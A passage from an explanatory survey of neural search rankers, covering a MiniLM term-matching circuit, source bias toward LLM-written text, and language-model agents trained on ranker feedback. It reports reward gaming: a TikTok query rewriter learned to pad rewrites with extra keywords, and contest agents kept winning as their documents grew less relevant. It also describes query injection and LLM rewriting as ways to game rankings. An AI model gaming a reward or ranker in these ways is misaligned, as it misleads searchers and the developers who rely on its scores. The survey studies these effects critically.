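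Some of this follows from the arithmetic of attention. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, each copy of "Quebec" gets a weight of *w* and all other tokens together get *R*. The share that goes to *n* copies is then

$$\frac{nw}{nw+R}=\frac{n}{n+R/w}$$

BM25 has the same form, with the word count in place of *n*. If *R*/*w* is 1.2, one, two and three copies get 45%, 63% and 71% of the weight, the same proportions as BM25's multipliers of 1.00, 1.38 and 1.57. Any head that treats all copies of a word alike will show diminishing returns, so the levelling off is only weak evidence that MiniLM learned this from search data.

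By the same arithmetic, irrelevant text should lower the share by increasing *R*, much as BM25 penalises long documents. The evidence for this is contradictory. Lu and colleagues appended up to five off-topic sentences to each passage. They report in the main text that attention in the matching heads fell, but in the appendix that it rose even as the relevance score fell. Added text therefore affects the score, but it isn't clear what the matching heads contribute to the change.

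In the two query contextualisation heads, all the query's tokens attend mostly to its one or two rarest words. For the query "Where is Wellesley", the tokens for "where" and "is" would pick up some of the evidence that the passage mentions Wellesley. BM25, which scores each query word separately, has no counterpart to these heads.

The four scoring heads then move information from the query tokens to the start marker. The extra "Quebec" in the passage therefore affects the score mostly by changing the vectors of the query's own words. Head 10.1 takes information mainly from the rarest query words, 10.4 and 10.7 from moderately rare ones, and 10.10 from common ones. In the first version of the study, Lu and colleagues report correlations with rarity of 0.88 for 10.1, 0.78 for 10.4, 0.80 for 10.7, and only 0.21 for 10.10.

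The same four attention heads carried the signal for both repeated and related words, although repeated words had the larger effect. The reranker seems to use mostly the same components to score exact wording and meaning.

### Where the model stores word rarity

BM25 gets each word's rarity weight by counting documents, but MiniLM has only one passage in front of it and nothing to count. Lu and colleagues looked for stored rarity values in the embedding matrix *W*, using singular value decomposition. This method writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, with the largest contributions first:

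$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each *u* contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, each *v* is a direction in the 384-dimensional space, and each σ is the size of that component's contribution. In the largest component, the numbers in *u* correlated at −0.71 with word rarity in MS MARCO, so rare words tend to have low values. This component accounts for about half of the variation in rarity.

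A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these numbers, so the researchers changed them. For a query such as "computer science department number", they made two documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science". They edited the stored value for "computer" to match that of a rarer word, which raised the first document's score more than the second's. Editing it to match that of a more common word had the opposite effect. Both trends reversed slightly at some edit strengths. Head 10.1 also put more weight on "computer" when the value was that of a rarer word, which is consistent with the proposed circuit.

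This is good evidence that the direction affects how much a word counts, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else. The edit changes the word's vector in both the query and the document, so it may also have changed how strongly the two copies match. In ordinary text, the stored rarity values were nearly unrelated to the matching heads' weights (a correlation of 0.14), but that may not hold after the edits, some of which multiplied a value by up to 40. The test documents also repeated one word three times, unlike the documents people search for.

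### How much of the score the circuit explains

To check whether these parts combine as they do in BM25, Lu and colleagues tried to predict MiniLM's scores with a simple formula:

$$\hat{s}=\sum_i\left(a_i r_i+b_i M_i+c_i r_i M_i\right)$$

For each query token *i*, *r* is the token's stored rarity and *M* combines the weights that the 13 matching heads put on the passage. The last term multiplies rarity by matching, as BM25 does. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 80% of the data and tested the formula on the rest.

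On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the predictions correlated with MiniLM's scores at 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25's scores. The researchers then fitted new formulas on 12 other collections, one for each query length. The median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. The formula also has an advantage over BM25 because its inputs include MiniLM's own attention weights. The researchers compared it only with BM25 and random inputs, and didn't test it without the last term, so the good fit doesn't show that MiniLM multiplies matching by rarity.

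The formula did worse at ranking, averaging 45.1 on NDCG@10, a 0-to-100 measure of ranking quality, against 51.0 for MiniLM and 52.7 for BM25. The paper describes the formula as reaching 88% "alignment" with MiniLM's effectiveness, which is the formula's score divided by MiniLM's. By that measure, random inputs would reach 69% and BM25 103%. The test reranked only BM25's top ten documents for each query, which limits how badly any method can do. The formula's order did agree with MiniLM's more than BM25's order did, with average rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.39, but agreement varied widely between queries.

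### Repeated words in a dense retriever

Chen and colleagues had already used activation patching on TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers. They took the top 100 passages for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries and added one query word to the end of each passage. They studied the 100 queries for which this changed the scores most. Copying the outputs of four attention heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) into the baseline run raised the score at least as much as adding the word did.

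TAS-B processes the passage without the query, so its attention heads can't detect whether a repeated word is a query word. The two earliest of the four heads link copies of the same word within the passage. All four had a large effect on the highest-ranked 10% of passages and almost none on the lowest-ranked 10%. They seem to amplify existing evidence of relevance, so repeating a word would help a passage on the query's subject more than it would help an unrelated passage.

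Van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* and corrected the original code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place. Only three of the four heads then stood out. When they put the query word at the start of the passage instead of the end, patching the same three heads lowered the score.

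Van Marken and Petcu also added the query word up to 11 times. The second copy lowered the score in about 8% of passages, and the eleventh lowered it in 39%. An extra copy of a query word never lowers a BM25 score if the document's length stays the same. They removed the cases where the score fell before looking for attention heads with diminishing returns, so the smooth, BM25-like curve they found describes only the passages in which repetition still helped.

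### Other cross-encoders

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, studied MonoBERT, a cross-encoder of the kind Nogueira and Cho introduced. They blocked attention between different parts of the input and measured how much worse the model ranked passages. With nothing blocked, it scored 81 on NDCG@10. Blocking all attention from the start marker lowered this to 48, the level of a random ranking, but blocking only the route from the query tokens to the start marker left it at 79. Blocking attention in either direction between query and passage lowered the unblocked score by no more than two points.

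MonoBERT can evidently get the information to the start marker by other routes when one is blocked, and MiniLM might be able to do the same. Path patching can show that the scoring heads carry a signal from the query tokens, but it can't show that the model would fail without that route.

A larger study by the same group, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026), compares MiniLM with two sizes of MonoBERT and supports much of the circuit. Specialised heads link identical words in the early and middle layers, and words with similar meanings in the last layers. Information about relevance collects in the query tokens and moves to the start marker only at the end.

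The study also found that some neurons in the feed-forward networks are important. These networks, which Lu and colleagues left out of their analysis, may account for part of the unexplained 30%. Unlike both MonoBERT models, MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a passage is *not* relevant. BM25 starts at zero and adds points for each match, but a model that starts high and subtracts points for missing matches could respond to a repeated word in much the same way. The patching results may therefore fit either description.

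### Large language models

Evidence on larger rerankers is less specific. In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024) studied four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all trained on MS MARCO to rerank. They used probes, simple regressions trained to predict a property of the text from the model's internal values. The probes predicted almost perfectly how many of the query's words appeared in a passage. They also predicted the average frequency of the query words relative to the passage's length, but not the total frequency or the BM25 score.

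These models may therefore represent the number of different query words in a passage better than the number of times those words are repeated. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Chowdhury and colleagues partly addressed this by estimating how much the neurons behind their best probes contributed to the ranking. In about 80% of cases, these neurons were in the top 5% of neuron groups by estimated contribution.

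Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, which they prompted to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a passage was relevant. They measured each component's effect as

$$IE=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

*D* is the raw value for "yes" minus the raw value for "no". An effect of 1 means that patching in one component from the run with the relevant passage fully restores the "yes". The first feed-forward network had an effect of up to 0.64 at the passage's tokens. No single attention head linking the query to the passage had an effect much above 0.1.

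Disabling 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, chosen for their large effects, made its relevance judgements no better than guessing, while disabling 80 random heads made no difference. Some of the 80 chosen heads mainly produce the word "yes" or "no", so they may not all assess relevance. Disabling only the 20 heads with the largest effects at the passage's tokens had little effect, perhaps because other heads carried the same information.

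Liu and colleagues swapped whole passages, so their results can't show what a repeated word does. They do show that an analysis that leaves out the feed-forward networks can miss a large part of the computation, at least in this model.

Some rerankers calculate a passage's score directly from attention. *Re³Rank* (2026) describes one such design, which adds up the attention that the query's tokens put on each passage and uses the total as the score. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of heads, mostly in the middle layers, account for most of the performance of attention-based rerankers. If repeated query words attract more attention in the heads used for scoring, they will raise the passage's score.

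### Does the circuit explain the injection results?

If MiniLM's matching heads produce diminishing returns, each extra copy of a pasted query should help less than the one before. Tamber and Lin found this pattern when they tested the model. The same happened with keywords alone, where the second copy raised the first-place rate by 5.5 percentage points and the third by 1.9.

The agreement is suggestive, but the two studies used very different texts. Lu and colleagues mostly added one word to the end of a passage that a search had returned for the query, while the injection study put the whole query at the start of random passages. The studies also used different measures, and a first-place rate can level off while scores keep rising. Diminishing returns also appeared in monoT5, where nobody has traced this circuit, so we can't identify the mechanism from the pattern.

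Other injection results fit the circuit less well. Very common words carry little weight in BM25, so pasting in only the keywords should work almost as well as pasting in the whole query. With MiniLM it worked only about half as well. The query contextualisation heads might explain the difference, since they involve all of the query's words, but something outside the circuit might also explain it. MiniLM also ranked the injected passage first far more often when the query was at the start of the passage than at the end, while BM25 ignores position.

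A direct test would combine the two methods by pasting a second copy of the query into a random passage while holding the 13 matching heads at the outputs they had with one copy. If the score no longer rose, those heads would be responsible for the gain. If it still rose, much of the effect would have to come from elsewhere in the model, such as other heads or the feed-forward networks.

### Is this a shallow heuristic?

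This computation recognises related words, gives rare words more influence and lets the words of a query affect each other, so calling it shallow may seem unfair. The simple formula's errors could also come from more sophisticated processing that nobody has identified yet.

Although the reranker matches words by meaning, no step in the circuit found so far checks whether the passage answers the query. In the "Toronto" version of the example, the added word gives no information about Quebec, yet it affects the score through the same heads as a second "Quebec" would. An author could exploit this by using related words instead of obvious repetition, though the gain would probably be smaller. The circuit can therefore fairly be called shallow in how little it needs to find in a passage before it raises the score, though not in how it compares words.

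## How training data teaches rankers to favour machine-written text

Many neural rankers score machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, a preference researchers call source bias. An author who uses a language model only to save time may therefore rank higher without intending to. Recent experiments suggest that rankers learn much of this bias from the passages people have labelled as relevant.

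### The first reports

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, used Llama 2 to rewrite every document in two collections, 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia texts (NQ320K). They told it only to rewrite the text and didn't give it the queries, so it couldn't work query wording into the rewrites. They then mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran several rankers on the combined collection.

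Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. (The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues.)

To measure the preference, Dai and colleagues calculated a ranking score *H* that counts only human-written documents as relevant, and a score *L* that counts only machine-written ones:

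$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-L}{(H+L)/2}\times 100\%$$

A negative value means the ranker favours machine text. For the top-ranked result, four dense retrievers scored between −7% and −52%, while BM25 favoured the human originals by 24% on SciFact and 17% on NQ320K. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, BM25 favoured neither for the top result, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also reports that word-matching formulas vary in which they favour.

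When measured over the top five results, the retrievers' bias shrank to between −2% and −21%. Both versions of a good document often reach the top five, so the bias mostly affects which of the two comes first.

### Is it because machine text is predictable?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of |*d*| words, it is

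$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{i=1}^{|d|}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. Language models tend to write the words they find likely, so their text usually has low perplexity.

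Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that this predictability causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher scores from the dense retriever ANCE, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. But each data point averaged all the documents at one temperature, which removes the differences between individual documents. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well perplexity predicts the score of any one text.

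Wang and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of perplexity with a method called instrumental variables, using the text's source (human or machine) as the instrument. With only two sources, the estimate is essentially a ratio:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{mean score of machine text}-\text{mean score of human text}}{\text{mean perplexity of machine text}-\text{mean perplexity of human text}}$$

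The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, it was significant for only one of six retrievers.

This method is valid only if perplexity is the sole difference between the two sources that affects the score. Machine rewrites can also be shorter, more focused or more specific in their vocabulary, and the ratio would include the effects of these differences in the estimated effect of perplexity. The method therefore shows that the retrievers favour machine text, which was already known, but not that perplexity is the reason.

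Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Most neural retrievers start as language models that learned to fill in missing words. Under certain assumptions, changing a document's vectors so that its words become easier to predict also raises its relevance score. They therefore call source bias "an inherent issue" in such retrievers, and expect better rankers to be more biased. The assumptions are strong. One is that training for search does not disturb the match between the model's vectors and its word predictions.

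### Thirteen retrievers and fourteen datasets

If the bias came with the underlying language model, retrievers that had never seen a relevance label should have it too. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested this with 14 datasets from Cocktail, a benchmark that pairs human passages with Llama 2 rewrites. Their measure looks at the source of the top five passages, whether or not these are relevant:

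$$\Delta\text{NDSR@5}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Here *s* is +1 if the passage in place *i* is human-written and −1 if it is machine-written. The weights *w* make higher places count more. The result runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). If human passages take places one, three and five and machine passages take places two and four, the result is +0.28.

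The table counts how many combinations of model and dataset had a negative value, however small.

| Retrievers | Combinations favouring machine text |
| --- | --- |
| Five trained on relevance labels | 70 of 70 |
| Five general-purpose embedding models | 29 of 70 |
| Three trained without labels | 16 of 42 |
| The same three after training on MS MARCO | 38 of 42 |

The five retrievers trained on relevance labels averaged between −0.10 and −0.12. The pattern is very consistent across the 14 datasets, although three of them share the MS MARCO passages and so aren't independent of one another.

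The last two rows are the best evidence that training on relevance labels causes the bias, because they compare the same models before and after that training. On MS MARCO, Contriever fell from +0.280 to +0.012, which is close to neutral. SimCSE, another model trained without labels, went from +0.384 to −0.053. Of the 42 values, 34 moved towards machine text. In the other eight cases, the model already favoured machine text and training weakened that preference. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to pull models towards a mild preference for machine text, whichever kind of text they favoured before.

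A retriever can rank well without this bias. E5, a general-purpose model, ranked MS MARCO passages better than four of the five label-trained retrievers, yet favoured human text on 10 of the 14 datasets. This result counts against the trade-off that Wang and colleagues expect. However, E5's training included MS MARCO, which complicates the comparison between groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap in this way.

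Length explains only part of the bias. The Llama 2 rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, so Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write versions that were 3–45% longer than the originals. The label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, though often by less. On MS MARCO, for example, TAS-B's value shrank from −0.121 to −0.042. The switch from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5-7B may account for some of that difference.

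### What the labels reward

Huang and colleagues trace the bias to how passages that people marked as relevant differ from the rest of the collection. In MS MARCO, the marked passages have lower perplexity, by 0.21 standard deviations, and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, with perplexity 0.27 standard deviations lower. The marked passages may differ because annotators chose passages that helped them write an answer, and clear, well-edited passages are easier to use. The unmarked passages aren't all irrelevant, so this is only a rough comparison of relevant and irrelevant passages.

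The theoretical argument explains how a retriever could learn from this difference through contrastive training, which rewards it for scoring the marked passage above the others. For a model flexible enough to learn any scoring rule, the best possible score is

$$S(q,d)=C(q)+\log\frac{P(d\mid q,\text{right})}{P(d\mid q,\text{wrong})}$$

This compares how often a passage like *d* turns up as the right answer to *q* with how often it turns up as a wrong one. *C*(*q*) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the order. If *M* stands for a passage's content and *A* for its surface features, such as fluency, the ratio splits into two parts:

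$$\log\frac{P(M\mid q,\text{right})}{P(M\mid q,\text{wrong})}+\log\frac{P(A\mid M,q,\text{right})}{P(A\mid M,q,\text{wrong})}$$

The second part disappears only if right and wrong passages with the same content are equally likely to have the surface feature. Suppose 60% of the right passages and 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and any other passage loses the same amount. Using fluency makes the model's training predictions more accurate, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

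The argument applies to any feature that separates the two groups, but it doesn't show which features a real model uses or how heavily it relies on them. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for a shared signal inside the retrievers. The average difference between the vectors of machine and human passages points in a similar direction to the average difference between those of marked and unmarked passages. Removing that direction, or choosing negatives as polished as the positives, weakened the bias.

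In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) tested the general mechanism by putting a meaningless marker, "[X]", at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. In the test set, half of the relevant documents had the marker. The trained retrievers ranked relevant documents lower when they lacked the marker, while BM25 and retrievers trained on data with evenly distributed markers showed no such effect. This is strong evidence that a dense retriever can learn to reward a feature that has nothing to do with relevance.

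Valentini and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise documents labelled as relevant, using only the document vectors from real retrievers and no query. It worked well on several datasets but barely beat chance on SciFact and the medical collection NFCorpus. Among MS MARCO documents, the classifier favoured clean, objective, educational text over poorly formatted or commercial pages. Among answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, it favoured explanations of theory over step-by-step instructions. Chatbots often write polished explanations much like the text it favoured, but the researchers didn't compare human and machine text.

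### Perplexity explains very little

Huang and colleagues also compared perplexity with the scores of the five label-trained retrievers across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. The correlations were between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

The correlation with perplexity is probably too weak to explain such a consistent bias. With a correlation of −0.033, a perplexity gap of 0.27 standard deviations would raise a score by less than 0.01 standard deviations. The correlations with word rarity were weaker still. Fluency could still decide between two equally relevant passages, since most of the variation comes from differences in relevance. The labels may well cause source bias, but predictability and rare words seem to be at most a small part of what the models learned from them.

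Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the role of perplexity more directly. For each query, they took a relevant human passage and its machine rewrite and checked whether the more predictable version got the higher score. Across models and stages of training, it did so at a rate near or below the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 46.1% on SciFact for the Contriever model trained on MS MARCO, even though that model favours machine text.

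They measured perplexity by attaching BERT's original word-prediction layer to the retriever's own network. Later training had changed that network, so the layer may not work properly with it, and the measurements could be poor. Still, this test has the advantage of comparing two passages with the same content.

Both studies conclude that source bias comes from training and isn't built into dense retrievers. Huang and colleagues still give perplexity as an example of a feature that models may learn from the labels, while Xion and Nejdl argue that perplexity doesn't explain the bias.

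### Different training data, different preferences

Contriever also changed direction in Xion and Nejdl's tests. After training on MS MARCO, its Relative Δ for first place went from +20% to −26% on SciFact and from +18% to −23% on NQ320K. Xion and Nejdl report that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts models towards machine text, but three of their eight comparisons moved the other way. In those three, the model had strongly favoured machine text before the training, which resembles the pattern in Huang and colleagues' results.

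Some of these numbers are also unreliable because the training badly damaged several of the models, though the Contriever results are more reliable. One of the damaged models put a relevant abstract first for fewer than 10% of the 300 SciFact queries, so its Relative Δ of −76% comes from about 20 machine-written abstracts and 9 human ones.

The two studies seem to conflict on the effect of training on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. When Xion and Nejdl trained four models on human-written NQ320K passages, all four favoured human text on that collection, with Contriever at +96%.

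Xion and Nejdl tested these models on the collection used to train them, so the models may have learned the wording of those particular human passages. The two groups may also have trained with different kinds of wrong passages, which would matter a lot if the labelled-data explanation is right. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the machine-written version of NQ320K instead, its value fell to −50%, so the source of the training text can evidently reverse the preference, at least within one collection.

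### Evidence on rerankers

Most of this research covers dense retrievers, but Dai and colleagues also tested two rerankers, MiniLM and monoT5, on BM25's top 100 documents for the SciFact queries. The table shows how often a relevant document from each source came first.

| Ranker | Llama 2 rewrites: human / machine (%) | ChatGPT rewrites: human / machine (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 26.7 / 21.0 | 24.3 / 24.3 |
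| MiniLM | 21.3 / 32.7 | 18.3 / 35.7 |
| monoT5 | 19.7 / 39.7 | 21.3 / 39.3 |

monoT5 put the machine version first about twice as often as the human one. This is clear evidence of source bias in these two rerankers, though it comes from a single collection of scientific abstracts and from language models that are now old.

The experiment can't show whether the relevance labels caused the rerankers' bias. Valentini and colleagues say it is an open question whether cross-encoders learn similar preferences. In theory they should, because a cross-encoder that learns to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs has the same kind of ideal score as a contrastive retriever, so it also gains from any feature that is more common in the relevant pairs. A direct test would train one cross-encoder on several sets of labels and compare the resulting preferences.

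A large language model that ranks by prompt needs no relevance labels, so the labelled-data explanation does not clearly predict whether it will favour machine-written text. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which LLM judges overrated such text. By contrast, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that language models answering from documents can favour sources labelled as human-written. A reranker that receives only the text would not see these authorship labels.

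### How an unintended preference makes attacks cheaper

Source bias can affect rankings without anyone trying to exploit it. A hotel owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a description may rank above a competitor who wrote an equally good one by hand. The competitor then gets fewer visitors, though readers lose little if both pages answer their question.

Dai and colleagues warn that people could exploit this preference by rewriting text with a language model to raise its rank, and they compare the attack to the link spam that once targeted PageRank. The attack is easy because it requires no access to the ranker and, unlike query injection, no knowledge of the query. In the experiments, one general instruction to rewrite the text was enough. The rewritten text also reads well, so a filter for repeated keywords would not catch it.

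The same rewrite may also work on many systems. Valentini and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.69 in the document preferences of three retrievers that share much of their training data.

However, these experiments compared texts with the same meaning, so they don't show that polished prose can raise an irrelevant page's ranking. An attacker would probably gain most by copying a page that already ranks well, having a language model rewrite it, and adding an advertisement or a false claim. The rewrite could then outrank the original, but it might lose that advantage if the original's owner also had a language model rewrite their page.

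## Agents trained on a ranker's output

The language models in the ranking contests worked from prompts alone, and they mostly copied whichever document ranked first. Developers can also train a model on the rankings, so that it learns whatever behaviour scores well. Researchers have done this with models that edit documents and with models that rewrite the user's query before the search. A document editor usually works for one author competing against others, while a query rewriter usually works for the search company. The company gains nothing from fooling its own ranker, so any gaming by a query rewriter is an unintended result of training.

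### How a ranking becomes a training signal

Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, call their method reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. A language model writes several versions of a document for the same query, and a ranker puts them in order. The highest-ranked version *w* and the lowest-ranked version *l* form a training pair, together with the prompt *x*. The model then learns from many such pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

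$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w\mid x)}{\pi_0(w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(l\mid x)}{\pi_0(l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a document, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, 0.1 in this study, controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. (Mordo and colleagues used a weighted variant of this formula.)

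The method needs only the order of the documents, not scores or access to the ranker's internals. It also doesn't measure relevance, so the model learns whatever makes a document rank higher.

Mordo and colleagues made their document pairs with two methods, each yielding one pair per query. In static generation, the model wrote one document per query and then five edited versions of it. In dynamic generation, five copies of the model competed in a simulated contest, and the best and worst documents from one early round became the pair.

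### Winning 60% of rounds

The queries came from the 2022 TREC passage track, with 450 for training and 50 for testing. In each test game, five competitors started from the same relevant passage and edited it for 30 rounds. The ranker was a version of E5 not trained on search data, and it had also supplied the training pairs.

The best trained agent, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, took first place in 60% of rounds against a mix of untrained rivals built on other language models. It would have won 20% by chance, and its most successful rival won 11%. It won 75% against untrained copies of itself. Gemma and Qwen gained less from the same training, winning 34% and 33% of rounds against mixed rivals. Llama won 24%, no more than its best rival.

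The 60% win rate came from dynamic generation. With static generation, Mistral won only 29% of rounds against the mixed rivals. Its win rate fell from half of the first rounds to 22% of the last, as its rivals improved their documents. With dynamic generation, it won 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds, which supports the view that it had learned to compete with rivals who keep editing.

Training may have helped Mistral so much partly because Mistral was weak to begin with, performing worst of the four models in a trial contest. In a separate one-round test on documents from a student contest, Mordo and colleagues measured each change in rank as a fraction of the largest change possible. Untrained Mistral fell by 0.36 on average, and trained Mistral rose by 0.27. But Llama 70B and Gemma 2 27B rose by 0.27 and 0.30 without training. How much a stronger model would gain from this training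 is unknown.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes another small document editor. The editor's reward combines a document's visibility in AI-written answers with a score for following a set of writing rules.

### Rankers the agent had not met

An outside author can rarely train on the search engine they want to rank in. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that Pinterest still only plans to learn directly from live search results. Search engines take days or weeks to crawl, index and rank new content, and the reasons for a change in rank are largely hidden. An author could train on a public ranker instead, but that helps only if the result transfers to the target search engine.

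Mordo and colleagues tested transfer with Mistral, dynamic generation and mixed rivals:

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the test | Trained agent's wins (%) | Best untrained rival's wins (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5 | E5 | 60 | 11 |
| E5 | E5, trained on search data | 27 | 20 |
| E5 | Contriever | 28 | 25 |
| E5 | BM25 | 29 | 21 |
| Contriever | E5 | 50 | 15 |
| Contriever | E5, trained on search data | 44 | 17 |
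| Contriever | BM25 | 58 | 12 |

The agent trained on E5 lost more than half of its wins when the ranker changed, even when the new ranker was another version of E5. With Contriever as the ranker, its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant. The agent trained on Contriever kept a large lead with every ranker. Mordo and colleagues suggest that some rankers provide more general training signals than others. The Contriever agent may also have learned to use more query words, which would help explain its 58% on BM25, a ranker that rewards little else, but the study didn't test this.

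These rankers are all dense retrievers or BM25, so the contests provide no direct evidence about cross-encoders. Bigdeli and colleagues partly fill this gap. They trained a language model on sentences that had raised a document's rank with a neural reranker, then applied DPO to pairs made up of the best sentence that reached a target rank and the best one that missed it. They report that the trained model's sentences also raised documents' ranks with other cross-encoders, embedding models and LLM rankers.

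That task is easier than a contest because no rival edits its document in response. Some of the success comes from keeping the best of several attempts rather than from training. But the rules barred the training sentences from answering the query or containing its text, so a rise in rank is much more clearly a ranking error here than in the contests, where an agent could improve its document.

### Were the winning documents more relevant?

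For the first and last rounds, Mordo and colleagues also asked three crowd workers whether each document from the trained agent and one untrained rival was relevant. The relevance figures below are the average number of workers, out of three, who said yes.

| Contest | Agent | Wins in round 1 / 30 (%) | Relevance in round 1 / 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed rivals | Trained | 68 / 66 | 2.73 / 2.80 |
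| Mixed rivals | Untrained | 6 / 6 | 1.83 / 2.77 |
| Copies of Mistral | Trained | 88 / 72 | 2.73 / 2.23 |
| Copies of Mistral | Untrained | 2 / 14 | 1.83 / 2.30 |

In round one, the trained agent's documents were clearly more relevant than the untrained model's. But all three annotators had already judged the passage that every agent started from to be relevant, so the gap may be mostly due to the untrained model making the passage worse. The student-contest test also suggests this. On a measure of how many of a document's sentences are supported by the original, trained Mistral scored 0.41 and untrained Mistral 0.35, while the students scored 0.79.

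By round 30, the workers saw almost no difference in relevance, but the trained agent was still winning 66% of rounds against mixed rivals, while the untrained one was winning 6%. The trained agent seems to have an advantage with the ranker but not with readers. However, the relevance scale stops at three and can't show much improvement beyond 2.8, so the winning documents may have been better in ways it missed.

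The contest against copies of Mistral gives more reason to suspect exploitation. The trained agent won 72% of rounds even though its relevance fell from 2.73 to 2.23, slightly below its rival's. With only 50 queries, the fall wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't prove exploitation.

### A query rewriter that learned to hedge

A search company can train a model on its own ranker's output and get scores immediately. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok query rewriter that had been in use for over five months, with weekly retraining. It handles searches made just after watching a video. For example, someone who searches for "starter" after watching a baking video probably wants sourdough, not a car part. The rewriter, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, takes the query and the last video and writes a more specific query, which the search system uses as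 an extra signal alongside the original.

Nobody can label the perfect rewrite, so the reward comes from the relevance model that ranks videos in the live system. It scores each rewrite against videos with high click rates (*S*_pos), videos that people mostly saw and ignored (*S*_neg), and five random videos (*S*_rand). Apart from upper and lower limits, the reward is

$$r=\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

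For each search, the model writes 30 rewrites, and the best two and worst two form the training pairs. The reward uses clicks, which reflect what people wanted, but the relevance model still scores how well a rewrite matches a video, so any bias in that model becomes part of the reward.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and the share that hit the 30-token limit rose sharply, while the reward measures kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes.

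The rewriter had learned to add clauses that covered several possible meanings of the query. The relevance model was mildly biased towards videos that shared words with the query, and the clicked videos typically covered more meanings than the ignored ones, so the extra keywords raised *S*_pos a little and left *S*_neg almost unchanged. The length limit hid part of the problem. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, as it does in live search, so rewrites that would have run longer were not penalised.

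The rewriter exploited the same weakness as query injection, but by adding words to the query instead of the document. It learned to do this during training, without any information about the bias from its developers.

### The penalty and the promotion gate

Wen and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by

$$\min\left(\frac{25}{L},1\right)^{0.05}\times 0.98^{c}$$

where *L* is the rewrite's length in tokens, and *c* is 1 if the limit cut it off and 0 otherwise. A 30-token rewrite that hits the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. That can still be enough to change which rewrites count as the best and worst of the 30.

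To measure the effect, they later trained two versions on the same week of data and tested both on the following week.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
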